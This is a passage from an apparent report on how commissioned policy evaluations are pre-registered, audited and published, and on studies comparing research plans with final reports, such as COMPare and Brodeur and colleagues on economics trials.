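The exemptions from registration are also broad. A department need not register or publish an evaluation plan that freedom of information law would exempt from disclosure. The Evaluation Task Force lists exemptions that may apply, including national security, commercial interests and the formulation of government policy. The policy exemption could cover an evaluation meant to inform a decision ministers have not yet made, which is when outsiders have most reason to know a report is coming. Departments also decide for themselves whether to classify or embargo a document.

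A department's own evaluation team oversees its registry entries, and a member of the department approves each one. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Registry FAQs*, the department should update an entry when the scope or method changes, but the guidance does not require it to keep the old wording visible. Blumenau and colleagues go further, asking evaluators to describe any deviation from the statistical plan and to report an analysis that follows the plan as closely as possible, even if the headline result comes from a different analysis.

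UK government departments have up to 12 weeks to publish a report, but as with GGGI's two-month limit, the period starts only when the commissioner accepts the report as final. The government therefore advises evaluators to agree publication plans with ministers' offices at the outset, so that nobody suspects that the findings influenced the decision to publish. Early agreement also makes it harder for a minister to delay a disappointing report. However, the same guidance still lists ministerial clearance as a required step before publication.

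If a department does not register its evaluations, the Evaluation Task Force first contacts the department's evaluation team, and can then take the matter to the statistics regulator and the Treasury teams that oversee the department's spending. The Evaluation Task Force (2026) also plans to attach evaluation conditions to departments' funding in the 2027 spending review and track whether departments meet them. This could be a stronger sanction than a complaint from the regulator, because departments need the money. Most of these duties do not apply to agencies and other public bodies outside the central departments. The government's largest projects are an exception and must register their evaluations even when an outside organisation runs them. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* adds that these projects must publish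 their business cases, including evaluation plans.

### United Nations agencies and the United States

United Nations agencies rely more on the terms of reference and the inception report. Under the UNEG norms, agencies should also publish their evaluation products, but the norms are professional standards and carry no penalty. Each UNDP office commits to completion dates by listing them with its planned evaluations in a public online database. It must justify any postponement or cancellation to its regional bureau. This protects timing better than coverage, because an office can meet its completion date by narrowing the study.

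In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires large federal agencies to publish an annual plan describing the significant evaluations they intend to carry out. Each agency also has an evaluation officer. In 2020, the White House budget office told agencies that specifying an evaluation's design and methods in advance was good practice. The Act does not require agencies to publish a full protocol for each study, and it sets no penalty for departing from the annual plan.

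| Rules | Who approves the plan | Is the plan public? | How changes are recorded | Is a publication date set in advance? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education Endowment Foundation | Its Grants Committee approves the design; its evaluation manager reviews the protocol | Yes | Labelled versions online; changes need written consent | Payment milestones have dates; the reporting timetable comes late in the project | The evaluator is not paid |
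| AEA RCT Registry | Nobody judges the design; reviewers check the entry | The entry is; the analysis plan can stay hidden until the trial ends | Dated log of changes | No | The association's journals require registration |
| UK central government | The department | The registry entry is, unless exempt; guidance differs on the full plan | In an updated plan or the final report | Expected date in the registry; 12 weeks from the agreed final output | Referral to the statistics regulator and the Treasury |
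| UN agencies (UNEG norms and UNDP rules) | The commissioning office | UNDP publishes its list of planned evaluations | UNDP offices must justify changes to the list | UNDP sets a completion date | None in the norms |
| US federal agencies (2018 Act) | The agency | The annual plan is; the Act does not require study protocols | Through the next annual plan | No | None in the Act |

These are the duties on paper, and how often organisations meet them is a separate question.

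### The Health-Led Trials protocol, item by item

Blumenau and colleagues describe five components of the protocol for the Health-Led Trials, a British study of employment support. The first states the research questions and the trial's expected effects. Readers can then check whether each question was answered, and the evaluators will find it harder to present a surprising result as one they had predicted.

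The second component describes the service itself. If the providers later offered something weaker, a reader could see that the evaluators had tested a different service from the one they described. A more detailed description makes such a change easier to see. The Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026), written for trials of policies on innovation and business growth, sets the standard as an explanation full enough for someone else to replicate the intervention exactly.

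The definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes probably protect coverage most. They stop evaluators from deciding, after seeing the data, whether a few hours of work in one week count as employment, or which outcome matters most.

The fourth component sets out who will be in the sample. Evaluators could otherwise leave out a group that did badly and describe the rest as the people the service was meant for. The Innovation Growth Lab asks for both eligibility and exclusion criteria, which makes such omissions easier to spot.

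Only the last of the five, an outline of publication plans, directly concerns when readers will see results. It protects timing if it gives a publication date or ties publication to an event such as the end of follow-up. A promise to publish "in due course" would not help a ministry with a decision to make. Blumenau and colleagues also expect protocols in general to include a timetable for data collection, which can help readers spot a delay months before the report is due.

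Because the evaluators recorded later changes as amendments, readers can tell whether an omission was planned from the start or decided later. But none of the five components covers what should happen if the commissioner is slow to provide data. A protocol mainly commits the evaluators, so the commissioner's commitments usually have to go in the contract.

### What auditors do when a client limits their work

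A company and its financial auditor also agree terms before work begins, in an engagement letter. Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210, which auditors in many countries follow, the letter records the audit's objective and scope and each side's responsibilities. Management must agree to give the auditor the relevant records and unrestricted access to staff. If management proposes a limit on the audit so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must refuse the job unless the law requires the audit. The auditor must also refuse later changes to the terms that have no reasonable justification.

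ISA 260 requires the auditor to give the board, or whoever else oversees management, an overview of the audit's planned scope and timing. The overview need not list every procedure, because disclosing the details could make the procedures predictable and so less effective. An AI evaluator may keep its prompts secret for a similar reason.

ISA 705 applies if management restricts an audit after it has begun. Suppose a company stops its auditor from counting the stock in a warehouse. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence, such as delivery records. If there isn't enough, the auditor judges how much the missing evidence could matter. If the possible error is large enough to influence someone relying on the accounts but confined to one part of them, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating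 that the accounts are fair except for the stock. If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion, stating that there is too little evidence to form one.

Unlike a commissioner's promise not to limit the work, this duty comes from auditors' professional standards, so the client cannot waive it. It applies whether records were withheld or lost in a flood, and the person relying on the report learns about the gap. In the training example, by contrast, the ministry might promise the research firm full attendance records and then fail to supply them for two centres. The firm can complain, but it may prefer to keep a good client, and the finance ministry may never learn that the promise existed. The firm and the client can also amend the contract to drop the promise.

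However, the duty does not recover the missing records. It works partly because lenders and regulators care about a qualified opinion, which gives management a reason to cooperate. An evaluator's note about missing data usually has no such effect. The EEF's published rating of how far readers can trust a result is a partial equivalent, but it concerns the reliability of what the evaluators measured. A trial could earn a high rating while leaving out an important outcome.

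Auditors also have a fixed standard for what counts as a limitation. Law and accounting rules largely determine what a company's accounts must contain, so the warehouse still matters even if management leaves it out of the engagement letter. The firm evaluating the training course has no such standard. If it reports only departures from its contract, it has nothing to disclose about displaced workers, because the ministry dropped that question before hiring it. To disclose that omission, the firm would have to compare its work with the decision the evaluation is meant to inform, and tell the finance ministry that it cannot say whether the course raises total employment.

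## Studies that compare plans with final reports

Anyone with both the plan and the final report can check whether the evaluators did what they said they would. The checker searches the report for every outcome in the plan and marks each as unchanged, changed or missing, then rereads the report for outcomes that were not in the plan. Suppose the firm in the training example planned to measure average monthly pay in the tenth to twelfth months after the course, but its report gives pay in the sixth month, omits job retention and includes a new table on trainees' satisfaction. The checker would mark earnings as changed, job retention as missing and satisfaction as added.

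Comparing the plan with the final report is mainly useful for finding changes that the evaluator did not disclose, since an evaluator may change an outcome openly and for a good reason. The comparison cannot identify questions that the parties left out of the plan, such as the effect on other applicants. It also doesn't usually show why an outcome was dropped, because the checker can't see the missing result.

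### Thirteen British policy evaluations

Vaganay (2016), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations*, compared plans with final reports for evaluations that British departments commissioned under the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. He started with 233 evaluations of pilots and experiments in three policy areas and kept the 13 that had a comparison group and a main result that was either statistically insignificant or the opposite of what the department had hoped for. He chose these results because they gave evaluators and officials the most reason to present the findings favourably.

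He then needed the plans, but the departments had no formal research protocols for him to use. He instead filed freedom of information requests for the technical specifications, in which a department tells bidders what it wants from an evaluation, much as in terms of reference. He obtained them for only two of the 13 evaluations, and treated each outcome listed in them as planned.

One of the two was Pathways to Work, a scheme for people claiming incapacity benefit. The department had listed six outcomes, and the evaluators reported four of them in an altered form. For example, the department wanted to know how the scheme affected the number of people leaving the benefit in the first twelve months. One of the nearest figures in the report was the effect on the chance of being in work after eighteen months, although people can leave a benefit without finding a job. The evaluators left out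 the other two outcomes, people's efforts to find work and the number of new benefit claims, and added two new ones.

The second, a pilot of early education for two-year-olds, also had six planned outcomes. The evaluators reported three as planned, changed two, left out one and added two.

Across both evaluations, nine of the twelve planned outcomes changed or disappeared between the tender and the report. A department writes its specification before it hires evaluators, and it may have agreed some of the changes with them at the inception stage. The Pathways specification asked bidders to be flexible in case the programme of work needed amending. Without an inception report, Vaganay could not tell which changes had been agreed.

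His sample also cannot show whether evaluators report good results more fully than bad ones, because every main result was disappointing. He could, however, check all 13 evaluations for signs that the evaluators had presented disappointing results too favourably, using six indicators from medical research. In seven executive summaries the evaluators drew attention away from the main result, and in five of those they suggested that the policy had succeeded overall. The headline finding in the summary of a study of restorative justice schemes was the eleventh outcome in the results chapter, the only one with a statistically significant effect across all sites. The Pathways evaluators counted a p-value of 0.09 as significant, citing their smaller sample of 3,291 people. Evaluators of another pilot for the same department kept to the usual 5% threshold with fewer than 3,000 people, and wrote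 plainly that they had found no evidence that their scheme helped people on sick leave return to work.

All 13 reports had at least one of the six signs. The most common was weakly justified subgroup analysis, which Vaganay found in 12 reports but rated as a low risk in two of them and moderate in five. Twelve of the 13 reports would still have at least one of the other five signs if this indicator were dropped, as critics could reasonably call it too strict.

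He expected evaluators to put more gloss on results where a senior politician had announced the policy, but found slightly less, with a correlation of −0.31. In a sample of 13, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated. He coded the reports alone, and seven of them only once. The study is good evidence that evaluators sometimes presented disappointing results too favourably, but it has only two cases on missing outcomes.

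### Sixty-seven trials in five medical journals

Medical researchers have far better records to work with. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every randomised trial that five leading journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a checklist under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change.

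For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If they could not find one, they used a later protocol with a log of changes or, failing that, the registry entry. One researcher listed the outcomes and searched the paper for them, a second checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the exercise. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change, and did not judge whether the reason was good.

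The trials had 97 primary outcomes, and 19 were missing from the published papers. Of 818 secondary outcomes, 367 (about 45%) were missing. Authors also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes reported as planned | Secondary outcomes reported | Correction letters published |
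|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 5 of 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 2 of 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 142 of 218 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 0 of 20 |

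Trials in the *New England Journal* nearly always had a public protocol and reported almost all their primary outcomes as planned, but they left out more than half of their secondary ones. These trials had listed about 18 secondary outcomes each, roughly twice as many as trials in *The Lancet* or *JAMA*. Five journals are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures fit the argument that a long plan can obscure what matters.

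Goldacre and colleagues counted strictly, treating each planned time of measurement as a separate outcome. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers had registered a measure of the virus "up to 8 weeks" but published it for weeks two and four, so Goldacre's team counted the planned outcome as missing. Many readers would consider that a small lapse. The totals also depend somewhat on the coding. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a tally of 354 missing and 357 added outcomes from the same project and trials, compared with 386 and 365 in the 2019 paper.

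Other teams have reached the same general finding, though. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier comparisons, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the comparisons also examined statistical significance, and found that the switch favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because researchers often could not see every outcome a trial had measured.

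The team then wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16, after an average of 150 days. The *British Medical Journal* published two as online comments and formally corrected one trial report. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

Editors at both of those journals said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although the papers reported several new ones. The *New England Journal*'s editors added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors said that they already checked papers against protocols, and that errors in a registry entry were the registry's responsibility.

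The editors of *Annals* more reasonably objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices and that early registry entries can be vague or out of date. Under CONSORT, authors may change an outcome if they say so, but across the 67 trials they declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added. The team did find a problem with the records of one trial, which had three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A commissioner and an evaluator who write a contract, a registry entry and a protocol could create the same confusion, so they should state which document takes precedence.

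### When the missing results are public

Checkers can learn much more if they can see the results that researchers left out. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a publicly funded American programme, made this possible by releasing the questionnaires and data from its national surveys, on which researchers compete for free places. Although a questionnaire is not an analysis plan, researchers have little reason to include a question they don't intend to use, because a longer survey means fewer people can take it.

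Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015), in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, compared these questionnaires with the published papers. About 60% of the papers omitted at least one outcome, 30% omitted at least one experimental condition (a version of the survey that some respondents saw), and about 80% did not report everything. Blattman (2015), in *political science cherry picking*, reports that the three researchers began with 249 studies, 53 of which had appeared in political science journals.

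The online appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* demonstrates the coding on a paper by one of its own authors, about warnings of terrorist attacks. The questionnaire had four conditions and 11 outcome questions, and the paper covered two conditions and four outcomes. The coding method overstates the gap in outcomes, because the researchers put one question only to people who had received no warning and another only to people who had received one, so neither could measure the effect of a warning. A fairer count would be four outcomes out of nine. Some of the other gaps in the sample may also be overstated for similar reasons.

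A second study, *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2016), used the public data to calculate the effects that psychologists had not reported. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. Lack of space alone would not produce this difference, because authors who cut results at random would drop strong and weak ones equally often. The difference would be expected if researchers measured several outcomes and reported the successful ones. About 70% of these studies omitted an outcome, even though the researchers knew that TESS would release their data.

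The studies cover academics writing short papers for journals that prefer striking results. A research firm writing a long report for a ministry has more room, and its client may prefer a weak result to a strong one. So although the studies show that omission can be selective, the ratios may not carry over to commissioned evaluations.

### What researchers do with their own plans

A pre-analysis plan commits economists and political scientists to more than a questionnaire does. In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2021) examined how detailed such plans were, using a sample of 195 from 2011 to 2016. The sample came from the American Economic Association's registry and a registry for research on governance and politics. For 93 of the plans, they could also compare the plan with a published article or working paper.

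About 90% of the plans stated clear hypotheses, and 77% of main outcomes passed Olken's two-programmer test. However, only a quarter of the plans explained how to handle missing data, and 8% had a rule for extreme values. The plans also often contained many hypotheses. In 29% of them there were more than 20, which allows a researcher to follow the plan exactly and still emphasise whichever few the results supported.

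In 61% of the 93 cases, the authors reported results for all their primary hypotheses in the paper or its appendices. Counting secondary hypotheses as well, the median paper omitted a quarter of the hypotheses the authors had planned to test. Authors added new hypotheses in 18% of the papers, and in 82% of those they did not say the hypotheses were new. They departed from the planned statistical model in 14 papers and mentioned this in one of them.

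By contrast, Ofosu and Posner found that when researchers had written a specific rule for missing data, extreme values or people who did not take up the treatment, they followed it every time. Only a minority had written such rules, and they may have been unusually careful. But this is some evidence that researchers keep precise commitments more reliably than they work through long lists. For the training course, a rule about what the firm will do if a fifth of the sample drops out may be more useful than adding a fifteenth outcome.

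Some of the omissions have innocent explanations. Researchers sometimes write one plan for several papers, so Ofosu and Posner looked for statements that the remaining hypotheses would appear elsewhere. An author can make such a statement and never write the second paper, so they may have excused some real omissions. Editors may also ask for cuts. The median published article left out 25% of its planned hypotheses, compared with 18% for the median working paper, though the difference was not statistically significant. The sample may also understate omissions, because many plans were private and only 58% of the authors whom the two researchers reached agreed to share theirs. Authors who had strayed from their plans may have been less willing to do so.

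These figures come from an early period, when many researchers were writing their first plan, and Ofosu and Posner expect later plans to be better. Willroth and Atherton (2024) write that researchers rarely follow preregistrations perfectly, but they rely partly on the 2021 study, so this is not independent evidence about recent habits. Adoption of plans has become easier to measure than adherence to them. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) combined figures from 19 journals with a survey of 519 researchers. It found growing support for open research practices, but disagreement over how comprehensive a registration should be.

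Comparing plans with papers also can't show what the same researchers would have reported without a plan. They might have left out even more. To study that, Brodeur and colleagues compared test statistics from papers with and without plans.

### Who does the checking

A public plan lets readers detect an omission, but only if they look for it. Ofosu and Posner surveyed members of two research networks in 2018, and 155 replied. Of these, 39% reported that a journal's reviewer had ever mentioned their plan, and 34% had consulted the plan of a paper they were reviewing. The share of papers whose plans are checked is probably much lower, because both figures count anyone who had this experience even once and the networks contain unusually keen users of plans.

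Authors often do not give reviewers a plan to check the paper against. Only 28% of those who used plans had ever sent one to a journal with the paper, and another 50% had assumed that reviewers could find it.

Imai and colleagues found that researchers consider a preregistered test more credible than one that is not preregistered. If few of them open the plan, authors can gain much of that credibility by filing one and then reporting what they like.

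Checking also achieves little if the checker has no power to change the report. Editors and reviewers at five of the most prominent medical journals had already reviewed the trials in *COMPare*, and the journals did not publish most of the letters in which the team listed the discrepancies. For the British evaluations, outsiders needed a freedom of information request to compare the plans with the final reports, and Vaganay usually could not make the comparison even after sending one.

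A commissioner is better placed than a journal's reader to catch and correct departures from the plan, because it holds the plan, sees the draft before publication and can withhold payment. A check like the one the Education Endowment Foundation already makes would take one to seven hours per trial and add almost nothing to the cost of a two-year evaluation. The evaluator could shorten the check by supplying the "populated" plan that Banerjee and colleagues suggest.

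But a check by the commissioner mainly catches omissions that the commissioner dislikes. An official who wanted the job-retention figures left out of the report would have no reason to complain when they disappeared. Researchers could use a plan to resist such an official, though most of those Ofosu and Posner surveyed had not yet used one to protect themselves against a partner with rival interests. The finance ministry would be a better checker for the training course, but it would need the inception report and the draft at least a day before it made its decision.

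## Studies that compare registered with unregistered research

To estimate what difference a prior commitment makes, researchers compare the results of registered and unregistered studies and look for signs of selection.

Researchers usually look for signs of selection near the threshold for statistical significance. They often express a result as a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Without selection, the number of results should not jump at 1.96. Suppose the firm in the training example finds an effect on earnings with a p-value of 0.06, then tries other definitions of earnings until one gives 0.04. If many firms do this, which economists call p-hacking, results pile up just above 1.96. Journals create a similar surplus when they reject insignificant results, which is known as publication bias, and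 researchers cannot tell from the surplus alone which of the two caused it.

Selective reporting does not always produce an unusual pattern of z-statistics around the 1.96 threshold. For example, if the firm drops job retention because the course had no effect on it, and makes an outcome with a p-value of 0.001 its main result, no such pattern will appear.

### Economics trials with and without a plan

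Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from the main results of randomised trials, reported in 314 papers that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. They used a generous definition of preregistration, counting the 83 papers whose researchers had registered the trial before its listed end date. Only 29 papers would have qualified if the deadline had been the start of the trial, so many of the other teams could have seen some data before they registered.

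The study's main method, the caliper test, counts the results in equal windows on either side of the significance threshold. The widest window covered test statistics from 1.46 to 2.46, or p-values from about 0.14 down to 0.014, and contained about 3,800 results. The share that reached significance was two percentage points lower in registered papers than in unregistered ones, or three points lower after adjusting for the journal, the year and the authors' backgrounds. Either difference could easily be due to chance, but a modest benefit from registration is still possible. The estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about seven points to an increase of about three.

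They also used a statistical model to estimate that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one among registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among unregistered trials. Of six further tests, five found signs of selection in the unregistered papers and three in the registered ones, but selection was harder to detect in the registered papers because there were fewer than half as many results to test.

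In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Brodeur and colleagues suggested two reasons why registration made so little difference. The registry may require too little detail to constrain researchers, and randomised trials may have little p-hacking to remove. The second reason is plausible, because an earlier estimate of the same ratio was 4.72 for economics papers that used instrumental variables, a method often used when researchers cannot assign people at random.

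Of the 83 registered papers, 44 had a pre-analysis plan, and these looked better than the 39 without one.

| Type of paper | Number of papers | How many times likelier a significant result is to reach print |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Registered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Registered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

The caliper test gave a similar result. Among registered papers, results near the 5% threshold were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to be significant if the paper had a plan, depending on the window and the adjustments. Four of the five estimates of this difference were statistically significant. There was no difference at the 10% threshold.

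This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who wants evaluators to write plans, but it is weaker than it looks because the comparison is with trials registered without a plan, which did worse than trials not registered in time. The share of significant results was about five percentage points lower in papers with plans than in unregistered papers, with a standard error of nearly four, so the difference could be chance. Trials registered without a plan may have done worse because some researchers file a minimal registration to gain credibility and then analyse the data as they like. Brodeur and colleagues raise this as a question for future work, and with only 39 papers in the group, the result could also be chance.

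The comparison of plans was not in Brodeur et al.'s own pre-analysis plan. They added it after suggestions from colleagues and seminar audiences, and they label it exploratory. They counted any attached write-up as a plan, whatever its quality.

They then read the registrations to check how precisely each stated its outcomes. About a third of the estimates in registered papers concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Published results matched vague registrations more often than specific ones (74% against 68%), probably because a phrase like "health outcomes" covers far more than "incidence of cardiac arrest". A commissioner that judged evaluators by how many of their results matched the plan would therefore reward vague plans. The caliper tests at the 5% threshold found no clear evidence that specific registrations reduced p-hacking.

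Registered papers reported more results than unregistered ones, about 59 per paper compared with 48. Researchers who had listed an outcome may have felt obliged to report it, which would help with partial coverage. But they may instead have measured more outcomes, and the count does not show how many they left out.

Brodeur and colleagues propose that registration require a plan with a minimum level of detail. They want authors to submit the plan with the paper, so that a referee or the journal's staff can compare the two, and to state in the paper which results were not in the plan. They also warn that compulsory plans might do less good than voluntary ones, since the researchers who now write plans may be those most willing to follow them. A ministry could impose these requirements through a contract, but it would face the same problem if the evaluator wrote the plan only to get paid.

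### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government funder. The trials date from before and after registration became compulsory, which removed researchers' choice about whether to register. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry before publication, while all 25 of the later ones had.

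| Result on the primary outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

If the true success rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose, those trials could have claimed a success, which would have brought the success rate close to its old level.

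But registration came too late to shape most of these trials. According to the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so their teams can only have registered partway through or afterwards. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, as did one of the seven that began later. Registering midway can still stop a team from switching outcomes at the end, but the success rate was already very low among trials that nobody could have registered at the outset.

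Kaplan and Irvin consider other explanations for the drop in reported benefits. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so a shift towards testing new drugs against effective treatments probably does not explain it. Better-run trials should have detected more benefits, not fewer. Selective publication is also unlikely, because about 88% of the trials they looked for had been published. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary care had improved, which would make it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit.

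The primary outcomes changed too. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later 25. A drug can often shift these measures without preventing deaths or heart attacks, so the change could explain some of the decline. It does not explain most of the decline, because among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event, seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards.

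The treatments are harder to compare, because the earlier trials included beta-blockers after a heart attack, while several of the later ones tested vitamins or hormones. Kaplan and Irvin reply that researchers had already studied nearly all the later treatments and that regulators had approved them, but a drug approved for one use can fail in another. Ten of the 25 later trials also came from only four grants, so the later trials are not 25 independent pieces of evidence.

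The funder's role is especially relevant to commissioned evaluation. Researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas the NHLBI was directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the later ones. If a funder with no product to sell insisted on a clear primary outcome, its agreement with the researchers may explain part of the decline that Kaplan and Irvin associate with registration. They do not claim that registration caused the decline, because too much else changed at about the same time.

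More recent trials show that results can change over time even when the rules don't. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals, all from 2010 or later, when registration was already standard there. The share with no significant effect on the primary outcome rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. The first period had only five trials, so the increase may be chance, but if a new rule had been introduced between the two periods, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the cause.

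### Papers that journals accept before the results

The largest gap comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports, which journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the results, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

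The figure of 96% is suspicious even without a comparison group. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if they achieved that and every hypothesis they tested were true, only about 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% without selection, they would need almost all their hypotheses to be true and much larger studies than most can afford. The 44% is easier to believe because, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false positive, it would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

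However, the gap between the two groups probably overstates the format's effect. If registered reports represented what all psychologists would find without selection, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely as a negative one to appear in an ordinary paper. Selection on that scale is possible, since researchers can shelve a failed study or rewrite the hypothesis to fit the data. But researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as a famous finding they expect not to replicate. An ordinary journal would be less likely to publish a failed replication, so the promise of publication matters more to researchers who expect one.

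A registered report also changes two things at once, because the researchers commit to a plan and the journal commits to publishing the result. Scheel and colleagues therefore treat less publication bias, fewer false positives or both as plausible causes. With ordinary preregistration, the journal makes no such commitment. Psychologists who have compared preregistered papers of this kind with unregistered ones have reached conflicting results, which gives some reason to think that the journal's commitment matters a good deal. In a commissioned evaluation, the closest equivalent is a contract that obliges the commissioner to publish whatever the evaluator finds.

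### Who registers, what they study and what journals accept

The economics and psychology comparisons both face the problem of self-selection. Careful researchers may be more likely to register and less likely to p-hack, in which case registered studies would look better even if registration did nothing. Brodeur and colleagues could adjust for some author characteristics. They found, for example, that people working alone registered less often and that experience made little difference. But they could not adjust for how careful a researcher is, because nobody has a measure of it.

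Trials in the five most prestigious economics journals were also 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered than trials elsewhere, and editors at those journals may prefer different results.

| Comparison | Do careful researchers choose to register? | Do the topics differ? | Do journals select the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics trials (Brodeur and colleagues) | Possibly; adjustments cover only some characteristics | Less of a problem, since all are trials from the same four years | Yes, and the tests cannot separate this from p-hacking |
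| Heart-disease trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | Little scope, since every later trial was in the registry | Yes, and medical care changed as well | Little scope, since most trials reached print |
| Psychology papers (Scheel and colleagues) | Probably | Probably | Yes for ordinary papers; the format is designed to prevent it |

The comparison of registered and unregistered economics trials is the most convincing of these studies. It covers a single method over a short period, and self-selection would, if anything, make registration look more effective than it is, because careful researchers should make the registered papers look cleaner. The near absence of a difference is therefore a reason to doubt that registration alone has much effect. Self-selection also weakens the more hopeful result about plans, because the researchers who write them may be the careful ones.

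Kaplan and Irvin deal better with self-selection, but they cannot separate registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a similar, unpublished study with a contrary result. Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals required registration and found no change near the significance thresholds. Both findings could be right, because a team that abandons its planned outcome for a much more impressive one distorts the paper without adding to the surplus of test statistics just above 1.96. Registration could therefore prevent that switch without affecting the result of Fang and Humphreys' test.

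A registration rule that applies to all researchers would be a better test of registration's effects if they followed it. The American Economic Association's journals began requiring registration for field experiments in January 2018, but only 35% of the results in those journals came from trials that researchers had registered before their end dates. Because the registry accepts finished trials, the rule did not create a clear group of studies with prior commitments. A funder could learn more by randomly assigning some evaluations to a detailed public plan and the rest to its usual terms of reference, then comparing what each group reports.

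### When a sponsor has a stake in the result

Most of the economists and psychologists in these studies chose their own questions and had no client who could block publication. The closest evidence on sponsors with something to gain comes from drug trials. Oostrom (2022), cited by Brodeur and colleagues, found that registration requirements made drug trials less likely to favour the sponsor's product. This suggests that a public record may help more when a sponsor is pressing for a particular result than it does among academics in general, though drug companies also face regulators who read the trial records.

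The direction of the pressure can also differ. A labour ministry, like an academic, usually hopes for a significant benefit, so p-hacking on its behalf would produce the familiar surplus of test statistics just above 1.96. A company testing its own product for harm would prefer an insignificant result. Selection on its behalf would leave too few results above the threshold, and an analyst who looked only for a surplus would miss the selection.

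None of these methods can detect a question left out of an evaluation or a report withheld by a ministry, because neither produces a test statistic to count. They also don't measure whether a result arrived in time. The firm evaluating the training course could leave out displaced workers, publish a year after the finance ministry's decision, and still pass every test for p-hacking.

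## Records of how late results are published

Suppose the research firm in the training example finishes its fieldwork in March and has agreed with the ministry to publish in July. The report comes out in November, which is eight months after fieldwork ended, four months later than agreed, and one month too late for the finance ministry's decision.

Researchers who study delay usually count from completion, because registries record that date and outsiders can find it without seeing a contract. But this method never counts an unfinished study as late. KFF Health News, in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the American regulator approved in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer ran a further safety study. Years later, the study had enrolled 21 of its 300 planned patients, so a deadline counted from completion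 would not have started. By then, the regulator had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

An agreed publication date can allow for how long the work should take, but the parties can change it, so an outsider needs to know the original date. The date of the decision is the hardest to establish, and an outsider often has to infer it from government announcements.

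### A one-year deadline for American trials

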